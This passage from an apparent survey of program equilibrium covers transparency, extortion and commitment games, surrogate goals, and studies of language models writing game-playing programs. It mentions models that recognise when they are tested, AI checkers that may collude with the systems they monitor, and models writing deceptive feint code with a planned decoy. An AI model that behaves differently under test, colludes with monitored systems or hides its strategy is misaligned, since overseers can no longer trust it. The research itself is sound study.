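Alice's program may not be able to read the probabilities off the robot's code. If it can only run the robot on fresh random numbers, as the FairBot does, it needs several runs. Suppose it walks out if any of *k* runs ends in defection. If the robot defects with a small probability *d*, Bob gains 80*d* when Alice's program stays and loses about 20*kd* from the walkouts, so *k* must be at least 4 to deter him. With one run, Bob does best with a robot that cooperates only 62.5 percent of the time. He then earns 31.3,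 and Alice loses 15.6 before the fee. Four runs at 2 each would leave her with 12. She could therefore pay up to 8 for an analysis that reveals the probabilities directly, which is 6 more than the fee for a single run.

### Seeing only part of the program

So far the inspector has learned either the robot's action or its exact probabilities. Often a player learns much less, such as which company built the opponent's program or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a transparency map. Both players choose from the same finite list of programs. For each program a player might submit, the map assigns a probability to every program on the list. The other player's program receives these probabilities as its belief about the submitted program and chooses its action from them alone.

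If the map puts probability 1 on the opponent's actual program, the result is an ordinary program game. If it produces the same belief for every program, it gives no information about the opponent, and submitting a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

To see what happens in between, Duclaux and colleagues define undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for every program it might submit, every belief its program might receive and every action, the list contains a replacement program that

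- looks the same to the opponent, because it produces the same belief as the original, and
- takes the chosen action when it receives that belief.

If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomizes, the program equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. For example, suppose two programs in the giving game are in equilibrium and both cooperate. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same but defects. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and player 1 gets 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not in equilibrium.

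Their proof treats each player separately, which leads to a stronger conclusion for the giving game: one player with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation. If only player 1 has such deviations, player 1's program must defect in any such equilibrium. Player 2 can guarantee itself 1 by submitting an unconditional defector and would get 0 by cooperating, so its program defects too.

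Black-box testing is a practical example of incomplete inspection. If a customer tests a supplier's program on a hundred sample orders, the supplier can submit a program that handles those hundred correctly and overcharges on all others. The tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish samples from real orders. AI models that recognize when they are being tested raise the same concern.

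For deviations to stay hidden, every group of programs that give the opponent the same signal must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, the signal can therefore sort the programs into at most four groups. If it sorts them into five or more, at least one program is alone in its group, and its author can't change its action without changing what the opponent sees.

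### How much transparency cooperation needs

Even when a deviation is visible, the opponent's program punishes it only if it reacts to what it sees. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight short programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which is the giving game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. They are an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that run the opponent against fixed test programs.

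With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which mutual cooperation occurs always, with probability 11/18, or never. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program is necessary. In simulations of 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures, where a program's share grows when it earns more than the average, every population reached full cooperation. Adding two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one named program, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 percent. The troll that defects against DUPOC cooperates with unconditional defectors, which helps them survive.

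Under partial transparency, each program receives a belief about its opponent that gives more weight to programs resembling the actual one. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance either by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently (behavioural signals) or by comparing the structure of their code (syntactic signals). The transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a level of 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half answers.

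Each program has a caution parameter α. It works out which programs on the list it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α. For example, DUPOC would cooperate with three of the eight programs. With no information about its opponent, their total probability is 3/8, so DUPOC defects when α is 0.5 or more.

Duclaux and colleagues raised the transparency level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The lowest level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium was:

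| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The switch to full cooperation was abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a level of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural signals, where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level.

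These thresholds depend more on how cautious the programs' decision rules are than on undetectable deviations. With syntactic signals, any two programs on the list produce different beliefs whenever the transparency level is above 0, so strictly speaking, every deviation is detectable. But a program that adds up probabilities and compares the total with α does not respond to small differences in beliefs. A program with a finer rule might sustain cooperation with less information.

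The thresholds for two of DUPOC's outcomes here also depend on whether short proofs of failed searches exist, which is an open question. The table assumes they don't. If they do, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more transparency always helps, because transparency also changes the inputs of the programs that are supposed to cooperate.

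Their interest in the question is the opposite of the charitable funds'. If one AI system is meant to check another, cooperation between them can mean that the checker doesn't report the other's misconduct, so a designer might want to keep their knowledge of each other below the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have the same effect in large language models, but their experiments cover only these small programs, so we can't use the thresholds to judge how much such models could safely know about each other.

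### One number may be enough

Agents can cooperate using a signal much simpler than a belief about every possible opponent. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld et al. let each agent see a single number that measures how similar the two agents are. They prove that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code, and show in experiments that agents can learn to cooperate this way with simple machine-learning methods.

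The result is less surprising given CliqueBot, which needs only a number that equals 0 exactly when the two programs are identical. A number that grows gradually with the difference is more useful, because a program can use it to tolerate an extra space and still punish a real change. The experiments of Duclaux and colleagues needed more information partly because their signals described only the opponent, without comparing the two programs.

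Whether cooperation holds depends largely on how similarity is measured. If a player can make its program defect without changing the measured similarity, it can deviate undetected, and cooperation fails for the reason given above.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) derives how similar two players must be to cooperate, measuring similarity by a number *b* between 0 and 1. In Prisoner's Dilemmas where the gain from defecting doesn't depend on the other player's move, when *b* is above a critical value, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and below that value mutual defection is. If *b* is the probability that the opponent's choice matches one's own, a player who defects in the giving game gains 1 and loses 3*b* on average, so the critical value is 1/3. This is also the lowest probability of retaliation that deters defection in that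 game.

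## Threats made by programs, and programs that resist them

So far, programs have used punishment to enforce outcomes that both players prefer to mutual defection. A program that punishes every departure from a target outcome can enforce a very unfair target just as well. The only limit Tennenholtz's folk theorem puts on unfairness is that each player must get at least its minimax payoff. In the giving game, player 2 could therefore cooperate only 34 percent of the time while holding player 1 to full cooperation. Player 1's expected payoff would then be 1.02, barely more than the 1 it gets under punishment.

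The harshest punishment in the giving game is to withhold a gift, which leaves player 1 no worse off than if the two had never met. In other games, one player can leave the other worse off than that.

### A program that extorts

Suppose one player, the extortioner, can destroy 10 of another player's value at a cost of 1 to itself. It submits this program:

```
run the opponent's program against this program
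if it paid 4, do nothing
if it refused, destroy 10 of its value with probability p
```

A target that refuses loses 10*p* on average, so paying is its best reply once *p* exceeds 0.4. At *p* = 0.5 the expected payoffs, the extortioner's first, are:

| | Target pays under threat | Target never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Threaten** | 4, −4 | −0.5, −5 |
| **Don't threaten** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes over the strategies in this table. In one, the extortioner threatens and the target pays, since it would lose 5 by refusing and only 4 by paying. In the other, the target never pays and the extortioner makes no threat, since a threat would cost it 0.5 and bring in nothing. The folk theorem also allows outcomes that are worse for the target. Its minimax payoff is −10, so programs in equilibrium could make it pay 4 and then destroy the 10 half the time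 anyway.

An extortioner that meets many targets and can't tell them apart has to guess how many will pay. If a share *x* never pays, a threat earns 4(1 − *x*) − 0.5*x* on average, which is positive as long as *x* is below 8/9. Threatening is therefore profitable unless about 89 percent of targets never pay. The choice of *p* affects this figure:

| *p* | Target's expected loss from refusing | Extortioner's expected cost per refusal | Share of never-payers that makes threats unprofitable |
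|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 80% |

Punishing refusals only some of the time reduces what the extortioner expects to lose by carrying out its threat, and the threat can still work if the extortioner knows what the target stands to lose. If it sets the probability of punishment, *p*, as low as it can while keeping the threat effective, the threat stops being profitable once a share *h*/(*h* + *c*) of targets refuse, where *h* is the harm to the target and *c* is the extortioner's loss from inflicting it. If *h* and *c* are equal, that share is half.

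By the same arithmetic, a single target can make threats against it lose money on average if its program pays with a probability below 1/9. But paying one time in nine reduces the target's expected loss under threat only from 5 to about 4.9.

Giving way by degrees works much better in the earlier dispute over a fair deal, where player 2's gift is worth 4 to player 1 instead of 3. Player 2's offer of 80 percent cooperation gives each player 3.2 if player 1 accepts it and 1 if not. If player 1's program accepts it 90 percent of the time, each player expects 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.98, slightly less than the 3 player 2 would earn by offering full cooperation. A small risk of rejection discourages player 2 because it stands to gain only 0.2 and to lose 2, whereas the extortioner stands to gain 4 and to lose only 0.5.

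### Who commits first

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) traces conditional commitments in one-shot games back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a player can make a threat by committing irreversibly to a conditional choice. In 1971 Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote MIRROR) studied "metagames", in which one player's action can depend on the other's fixed action, so only one player at a time can make a conditional threat.

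When both players can commit, the order matters. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies irrevocable commitments that, like smart contracts, can depend on the text of other players' commitments. In its example, player 2 holds a coin and decides whether to give it to player 1, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out the threat. If player 1 can first deploy a program that automatically triggers annihilation if player 2 keeps the coin, player 2 hands it over.

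For two players who move in turn and see each other's moves, a simple rule finds what the player who commits first can force. Let *A* be the outcomes it can bring about if the other player takes one branch, and *B* those it can bring about on the other branch. It can force any outcome in

threaten(*A*, *B*) = {*x* in *A* : some *y* in *B* has *y*₂ < *x*₂},

where *x*₂ and *y*₂ are the other player's payoffs. In the extortion game, paying leads to (4, −4), and refusing leads to (0, 0) or (−1, −10). Since −10 is less than −4, an extortioner that commits first can force payment. If the target commits first to never paying, the extortioner can only choose between 0 and a loss.

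A target that commits second can't save itself by the same commitment. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders whether to retaliate after a nuclear strike destroys the government. If an enemy could read the letter and had already ordered a strike if it called for retaliation, a letter that did so would cause the attack it was meant to deter. Similarly, a program can punish an opponent for submitting a program that resists threats. It doesn't need to understand the opponent's code, because it can check whether the code matches one exact text, as CliqueBot does.

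Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The name comes from the standard model of a leader and a follower. They compare two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can commit to a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, which costs the buyer its deposit. A computer can check resilience efficiently for two players who see each other's moves, but with more players the problem is NP-hard in general. A game that withstands commitments by a given number of players also withstands commitments by fewer, which shortens the check.

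### Refusing to read

The players in a program game submit their programs simultaneously, but a program that ignores its opponent's code gets some of the advantage of moving first, because the opponent has to adapt to it. Kovařík and colleagues prove a version of this for their inspection games, where a player whose opponent always inspects becomes the first to commit.

If an extortioner's program reads each target's code and threatens only targets that would pay, targets that never pay lose nothing. Every target then does best by never paying, and the extortioner earns nothing. The extortioner does better with a program that threatens without reading the code, as long as enough targets pay. Against that program, a target loses 5 if it refuses and 4 if it pays. Refusing makes threats less profitable, but this protects other targets only once about eight in nine refuse, and each target that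 refuses bears the extra loss itself. A population of payers therefore won't switch to refusing one program at a time. The change needs coordination, or extortioners that read the code before they threaten.

If two programs ignore each other's code, they can commit to incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows this with two AI assistants that have to agree on one of three meeting times. If both choose the first slot, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. The second slot reverses these payoffs, and the third gives each player 1. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both players get 0.

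Player 1 prefers slot 1 and player 2 prefers slot 2. Player 1 suspects that player 2's program picks slot 2 unless player 1's code is just "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. Player 1's best choice is then to submit exactly that code. If player 2 reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", they don't meet. Each player made the best choice given its beliefs, but both beliefs were wrong.

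A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, describes the same danger when each system needs time to verify what the other has done. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource, and both may lock in the demand before either notices the other's. Letting a program drop its demand when it finds an incompatible one might not help, because the opponent could read that clause and demand more.

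Programs that make conditional commitments also need a rule for what happens when those commitments contradict each other. In Bastianello and Ismail's example, one traveller goes on holiday if and only if the other goes, while the other goes if and only if the first stays home. No outcome satisfies both. In their basic model, every player then gets the worst payoff in the game. With two players, conditional strategies can still enforce only outcomes that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. With four or more players, this rule makes every outcome an equilibrium, including any outcome reached by extortion, because players can choose strategies so that anyone who deviates alone creates a contradiction and triggers a punishment that no player has to carry out.

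### Telling a threat from a punishment

A program that ignored all punishment would resist extortion, but punishment couldn't make it cooperate either. To yield to a FairBot but not to an extortioner, a program needs a rule for telling them apart. Steven Brams, whom Bastianello and Ismail cite, distinguished compellent threats, which push someone to act, from deterrent threats, which stop someone from acting, but the distinction doesn't help much here because "pay 4" and "don't keep the 4" are the same demand.

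*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in". The target can't check this by simulation. If it runs the extortion program against a program that always refuses, it sees destruction half the time, but this shows only what the code does, not what its author would do with nobody to influence. The target can judge this better from the payoffs of the base game, by working out what the other player would do for its own benefit if the refusal were fixed. Destruction would lower the extortioner's payoff by 1, so it would destroy nothing, which means its program makes a threat. A player facing a defector in the giving game would gain 1 by withholding its gift, so the FairBot's retaliation is not a threat.

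This rule gives the wrong answer when the punisher loses money by punishing thieves. Alice's program in the trust game sometimes walks away from robots that would have earned her money on average, so the rule counts her as threatening Bob. A better test compares what the target gets by complying with what it would have had if the players had never met. Bob gets 20 by complying, the extortioner's target gets −4, and each would otherwise have had 0, so only the extortioner is making a threat. But this test allows the lopsided demand in the giving game, because the target gets 1.02 by complying and would otherwise have had 1.

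Neighbours can't use a baseline of no interaction, since they can't avoid interacting. Suppose a factory saves 1 by discharging waste that costs a fishery 10, and demands 4 to stop. The factory is selling a service if the baseline is what it would do anyway, but making a threat if the baseline is the fishery's right to clean water. A factory could also install equipment that makes discharging cheaper before it states its demand, so that discharging becomes what it would do anyway. Whoever writes a program therefore has to choose the baseline, and two people who choose differently may each write a program that treats the other's punishments as threats.

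### Making the clash harmless

If programs will sometimes make incompatible demands, their authors can at least reduce the damage. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that each appoint a representative to decide whether to claim a desert with oil under it. Each country can send its army or only its leader. A country with an army defeats one without, so both representatives will raise armies, and the game they actually play is:

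| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send only their leaders, the payoffs are the same except that conflicting demands give each country 1 instead of −3, because no war follows. The countries therefore tell their representatives to send only leaders, but to treat conflicting demands as if they still gave −3. The game looks the same to the representatives, so they presumably act as they would have before, but conflicting demands no longer lead to war.

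Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it is certain to leave every original player at least as well off. This guarantee rests on two assumptions about the representatives: they ignore strictly dominated actions, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The original players don't have to predict how often the representatives will demand the desert. If the representatives played the equilibrium in which each demands it a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in sixteen, and the change would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

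Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's. Otherwise one country could send its army against a country that had sent only a leader, getting 5 while the other got −5. The countries can write this condition into programs that read each other, so the improvement can be a program equilibrium.

In some games one player can make such an improvement alone. Against threats, the target's author can do this by giving the program a surrogate goal, which makes it react to some harmless act exactly as it would to real harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In the extortion example, the program could treat the extortioner burning 1 unit of its own money as if it were a loss of 10. The extortioner can then threaten to burn the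 money with probability 0.5. The program pays as often as before, but if it refuses, its author loses nothing instead of an average of 5.

The extortioner has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both are equally easy to carry out. Making the harmless one slightly easier would give it a reason, but *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that this weakens the target's bargaining position. If burning 0.5 were enough, threats would stay profitable until 94 percent of targets refused, instead of 89 percent. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as a main obstacle, because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

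Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues point out that surrogate goals, unlike a commitment never to yield, don't hurt the other player, who therefore has less reason to resist them. But the other player has to trust that the agent cares as much about the surrogate as about its original goal, which is easier with a short program than with a language model. The researchers tested four ways of giving language-model agents such a goal on 101 scenarios. The method with the fewest side effects uses three separate prompts: one detects a surrogate threat, one translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and one answers the translation without mentioning surrogate goals. This method and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, both did much better than telling the model to adopt the goal.

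### Promises that others can check afterwards

This kind of delegation requires insight into how a representative weighs outcomes, which is hard to get when a politician makes the decision privately. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for safe improvements that need only promises whose breach anyone can see afterwards, so that courts or reputation can enforce them.

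In their main example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. By default each claims the disputed part, either with its navy or by announcement. Instead, they can agree to write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and turn them over. Each combination commits them to a particular lottery over real outcomes, with these expected payoffs:

| What the papers say | Payoffs if they had done it | Payoffs under the agreement |
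|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, which is at least *v* when *v* is 5 or less. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for two navies, but their formula gives −4.) The paper game is the original game with its payoffs rescaled, so the countries should play it as they would have played the original, and neither can end up worse off. The extra value comes from outcomes they couldn't reach alone. For the pair (5, 2), the lottery gives one country control of the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and the other country control with probability 1/3. Two "navy" papers still lead to a real war half the time, because a milder result would change the incentives.

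When the lotteries can range over all real outcomes, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a scheme exists. Deciding whether the players could safely improve the game by giving up some of their actions is NP-complete. If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, and can jointly commit to act on it, a safe improvement exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after the players discard dominated actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the approach to a principal who decides which game a group of agents will play.

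### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who do have beliefs about their opponents would choose a safe improvement for themselves. Their players write programs of this form:

```
if the opponent's program also renegotiates:
    work out what the two default programs do against each other
    if both sides propose the same improvement on that outcome, play it
    otherwise, play the default outcome
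otherwise:
    play the default program against the opponent
```

The default program can be as uncompromising as its author likes. In the meeting example, both defaults insist on their own slots, which gives each player 0. If both programs also propose slot 3 as a replacement for that outcome, each player gets 1. A player might as well add such a proposal, because it can't hurt them as long as opponents who don't accept it treat the program exactly as they would treat its default.

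But the two programs have to propose the same improvement, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. So DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on how the opponent's program chooses its own set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

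Their main theorem shows how much this guarantees. Under its assumptions, players always have a best choice of program that gives each of them at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change improves it for one player without hurting the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each player.

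The reason is that player 1 can safely add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. Player 2 would have got at least 1 from any efficient deal, even one that gave player 1 everything else, so the offer gives player 2 no reason to bargain harder. Player 2 can make the matching offer, and the two sets overlap at (1, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the theorem's guarantee can't be strengthened, because in some equilibria players with mistaken beliefs do no better than these payoffs.

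The guarantee is weak in some games. In the giving game, cooperating with a defector is efficient and gives the cooperator 0, so the theorem guarantees each player only 0, which is less than either gets from mutual defection. The guarantee is most useful when conflict is far worse than giving in.

The theorem also assumes that both players know all the payoffs, can read each other's code exactly, and commit at the same time. Above all, it assumes that players believe nobody will punish them for renegotiating or for adding the safe outcomes to their sets.

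The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, which builds on this work, objects that an opponent may react to a crude fact about a program, such as whether it renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against programs that do. It also objects that the set-valued algorithm offers its fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressive, which "invites exploitation". The agenda suggests offering the fallback only to opponents that haven't raised their demands, but nobody has yet formally confirmed that this works. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the core argument still holds when one side commits first, though this too needs checking.

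Authors who expect a fallback may also choose different default programs. Suppose the extortioner and its target both renegotiate. When a threat fails and the extortioner's program is about to destroy the 10, the programs replace payoffs of −1 for the extortioner and −10 for the target with guaranteed minimums of 0 and −4, which a joint lottery can produce. At *p* = 0.5, the target now loses 2 on average by refusing instead of 5, so it stops paying. If the extortioner foresees this, it won't agree to renegotiate. With the fallback, the extortioner also loses nothing when a threat is refused, so it can threaten even a population in which almost nobody pays. The improvement is safe only for default programs that their authors would have written without it.

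The agenda proposes two conditions to deal with this. Participation independence requires a player's demands to be the same as if the other side had not joined the scheme. Foreknowledge independence requires the demands to be the same as if the player had known beforehand that the other side would not join. A player that demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 had it known that its opponent wouldn't renegotiate, satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. It is still an open question which condition opponents would insist on before agreeing to renegotiate.

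## What language models do when they play through programs

Most of the people who wrote the programs in the earlier sections knew the theory. Language models can now write such programs in seconds, and since 2025 a few researchers have had them play games by writing programs. The models predict fairly well what simple code will do, and they write programs that retaliate, mostly with ordinary tit for tat. But none of the studies reports a program that used random numbers to decide whether to halt or how strongly to punish.

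### Predicting what code will do

A program that punishes an opponent for its code depends on that code being read correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read programs. They took 239 Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They found the right answers by running the programs. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a random string so that a model could not recognize a strategy by its name.

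| Model | Released | Correct, original code | Correct, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | September 2024 | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 83.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | November 2024 | 83.0% | 75.9% |
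| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2025 | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 75.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are for models that reasoned before answering. Without reasoning first, Mistral Small got only 40.2 percent of the original programs right. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many of the 239 programs cooperate throughout, so it is unclear how well a model would do by always giving the same answer.

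The models made significantly more mistakes on the 85 programs that use random numbers. The test itself may explain part of this. A program that defects one round in twenty gets through ten rounds without defecting about 60 percent of the time, so if a single match determines the right answer, even a model that understands the program perfectly will often be wrong. Still, a programmer would most want reliable predictions for these opponents.

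Punishment can still deter defection in the giving game when a program relies on a model that makes mistakes. Suppose the program copies the move the model predicts for its opponent, and the model is wrong 12 percent of the time whether the opponent cooperates or defects. The program then defects against defectors 88 percent of the time and against cooperators 12 percent of the time. An opponent that switches from cooperating to defecting loses 3 × 0.76 = 2.28 on average and gains 1. A cooperative opponent loses 0.36 per encounter to mistaken punishment, which is a large loss but leaves it better off than mutual defection would.

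The greater risk is that an opponent can choose code that the model misreads. The library's programs were not written to fool a reader, so a model's average performance on them is weak evidence of how it would do against programs that were.

### The programs that models write

In the main experiment, Kimi K2 played both sides. A run had ten stages, and in each stage both players wrote a new program, first describing a strategy in words and then turning it into Python. The two programs then played ten rounds of a base game. While writing, a player could see the opponent's previous program and all earlier results. When the program ran, it received the opponent's current code as text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten runs for each pairing of players.

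The two base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma with the textbook payoffs and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

The players differed only in their instructions. Some had to maximize their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some could also mislead their opponent. GPT-4o (May 2024) then read each program, along with the strategy behind it and the opponent's previous program, and sorted it by what it was trying to do:

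- Players with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, sometimes copied parts of it, and seldom tried to exploit it.
- Players with the deceptive instruction tried to exploit the opponent most often. They were the only ones who wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead, with any real frequency.
- Players who simply maximized their score mixed defence and exploitation.

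The models therefore deceived mostly when asked to, and the deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. GPT-4o also had the players' private descriptions of their strategies, which an opponent never saw, so the deception may be harder to spot from the code alone.

Direct checks of the opponent's code were most common in the first stage and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler with every stage until most were variants of tit for tat that looked only at earlier rounds. The models still reacted to each other's code when writing new programs, and GPT-4o classed only 9.9 percent of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. The programs themselves no longer needed to read the opponent's code.

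Because the game lasts ten rounds, the experiment provides limited evidence about one-shot cooperation. A program can punish a defection in the next round, which is the textbook remedy and doesn't require access to the other program's code. The results show that Kimi K2 can find this remedy, but not whether it would write something like the FairBot if there were only one round.

### A hidden look-ahead

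Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full one program that a model wrote for the Coin Game under the deceptive instruction. According to the model's plan, the opponent's last program always chases coins by the same fixed rule, so the new program should go through its own possible moves, work out the opponent's reply to each, and choose the move with the best difference in scores. The plan also calls for a decoy function that looks like a simple rule, and for code that never mentions simulation.

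The finished program has the look-ahead but not the decoy. It predicts the opponent's move using a copy of the rule from the opponent's previous program, without reading or running the opponent's current code, so the prediction would be wrong if the opponent had changed its rule. As printed, the program also seems to pass its own coin to the prediction function where the opponent's coin belongs.

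The programs could use Python's random numbers, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no program that used them to stop a chain of simulations or to punish with a chosen probability. In the printed example, the strategy needs no randomness according to its plan, and the only random choice is in the decoy. The regress that ε-grounding solves may never have come up, since the prompts suggest parsing the opponent's code and don't mention running it.

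They also do not count how often a program punished an opponent by mistake. The closest evidence comes from a smaller test with the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of the model independently wrote looser versions of CliqueBot, which were supposed to cooperate with opponents whose code resembled their own. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves.

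When both programs had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. 57 of the 58 defections came either in the first round or after a program had already defected. We would expect this pattern if a few early misjudgements set off long runs of retaliation, though the study doesn't report what caused the first defections. It also can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the prompt, which suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat.

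### Which instructions spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population that starts with equal shares of the three kinds of player, where the kinds that score higher become more common. In the Coin Game, the players who simply maximized their score took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

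They describe these end points as approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose because the simulation compares the average payoffs of only three prompts. A fourth prompt, or the same prompt given to a stronger model, could upset any of these outcomes.

### Rewriting a program after reading the other one

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hold one player's program fixed while o4-mini reads it and writes a program in reply. The reply plays against the fixed program, and o4-mini uses any error messages and a record of the match to revise its code. After several revisions, the players swap roles. At the end, the procedure keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

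Language models used programs to play three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest, each player gets 11 if both choose the best action, but each loses 30 if one of them picks a particular neighbouring action instead. The programs reached the best outcome at once in two of the games and after one revision in the third.

They did worse in a grid world where two agents must stand beside the same piece of food and lift it together. Some matches came close to the best possible score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later revisions. At some steps the code crashed, so there was no score. Lin and colleagues say that these results are not yet stable.

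This is evidence that a model can read a program and coordinate with it, but not that it can enforce cooperation. When both players receive the same payoff, neither can gain at the other's expense, so the programs had nothing to punish, and the study reports no randomized behaviour. The model saw the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished program ignores that code. In the giving game, the same procedure should therefore end in mutual defection, because the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent is to defect.

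### A model that carries out the clauses

In Glass's dictator game, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) read the players' English texts and made all 81 decisions for the nine strategies. The model's answer is the player's move, so the player cannot later break a promise.

The winning strategy shares with whoever would share with it, which is the rule that Rubinstein said is not an algorithm. Two FairBots reach a decision through grounding, whereas in Glass's game the outcome depends on the model's judgment. In a printed example, Claude Opus 4.6 follows the recursion until it reaches two copies of the winning strategy facing each other, then concludes that they share because reciprocal strategies like tit for tat are cooperative by nature. Glass points out that this conclusion isn't logically necessary.

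GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both from mid-2026, later judged the same 81 pairs and also resolved this case as sharing. Their agreement is reassuring, but the cooperation depends on a shared tendency to resolve the recursion this way. If a model resolved it the other way, two copies of the winning strategy would take from each other.

An author could remove the ambiguity by borrowing ε-grounding and writing "with a probability of 5 percent, share; otherwise, do what the other player would do to me." Two copies would then always share, as two NicerBots always cooperate, and the model could work this out without drawing a random number. None of the nine texts mentions probability, and every decision is all or nothing. Glass notes that graded splits would allow punishments proportional to the offence.

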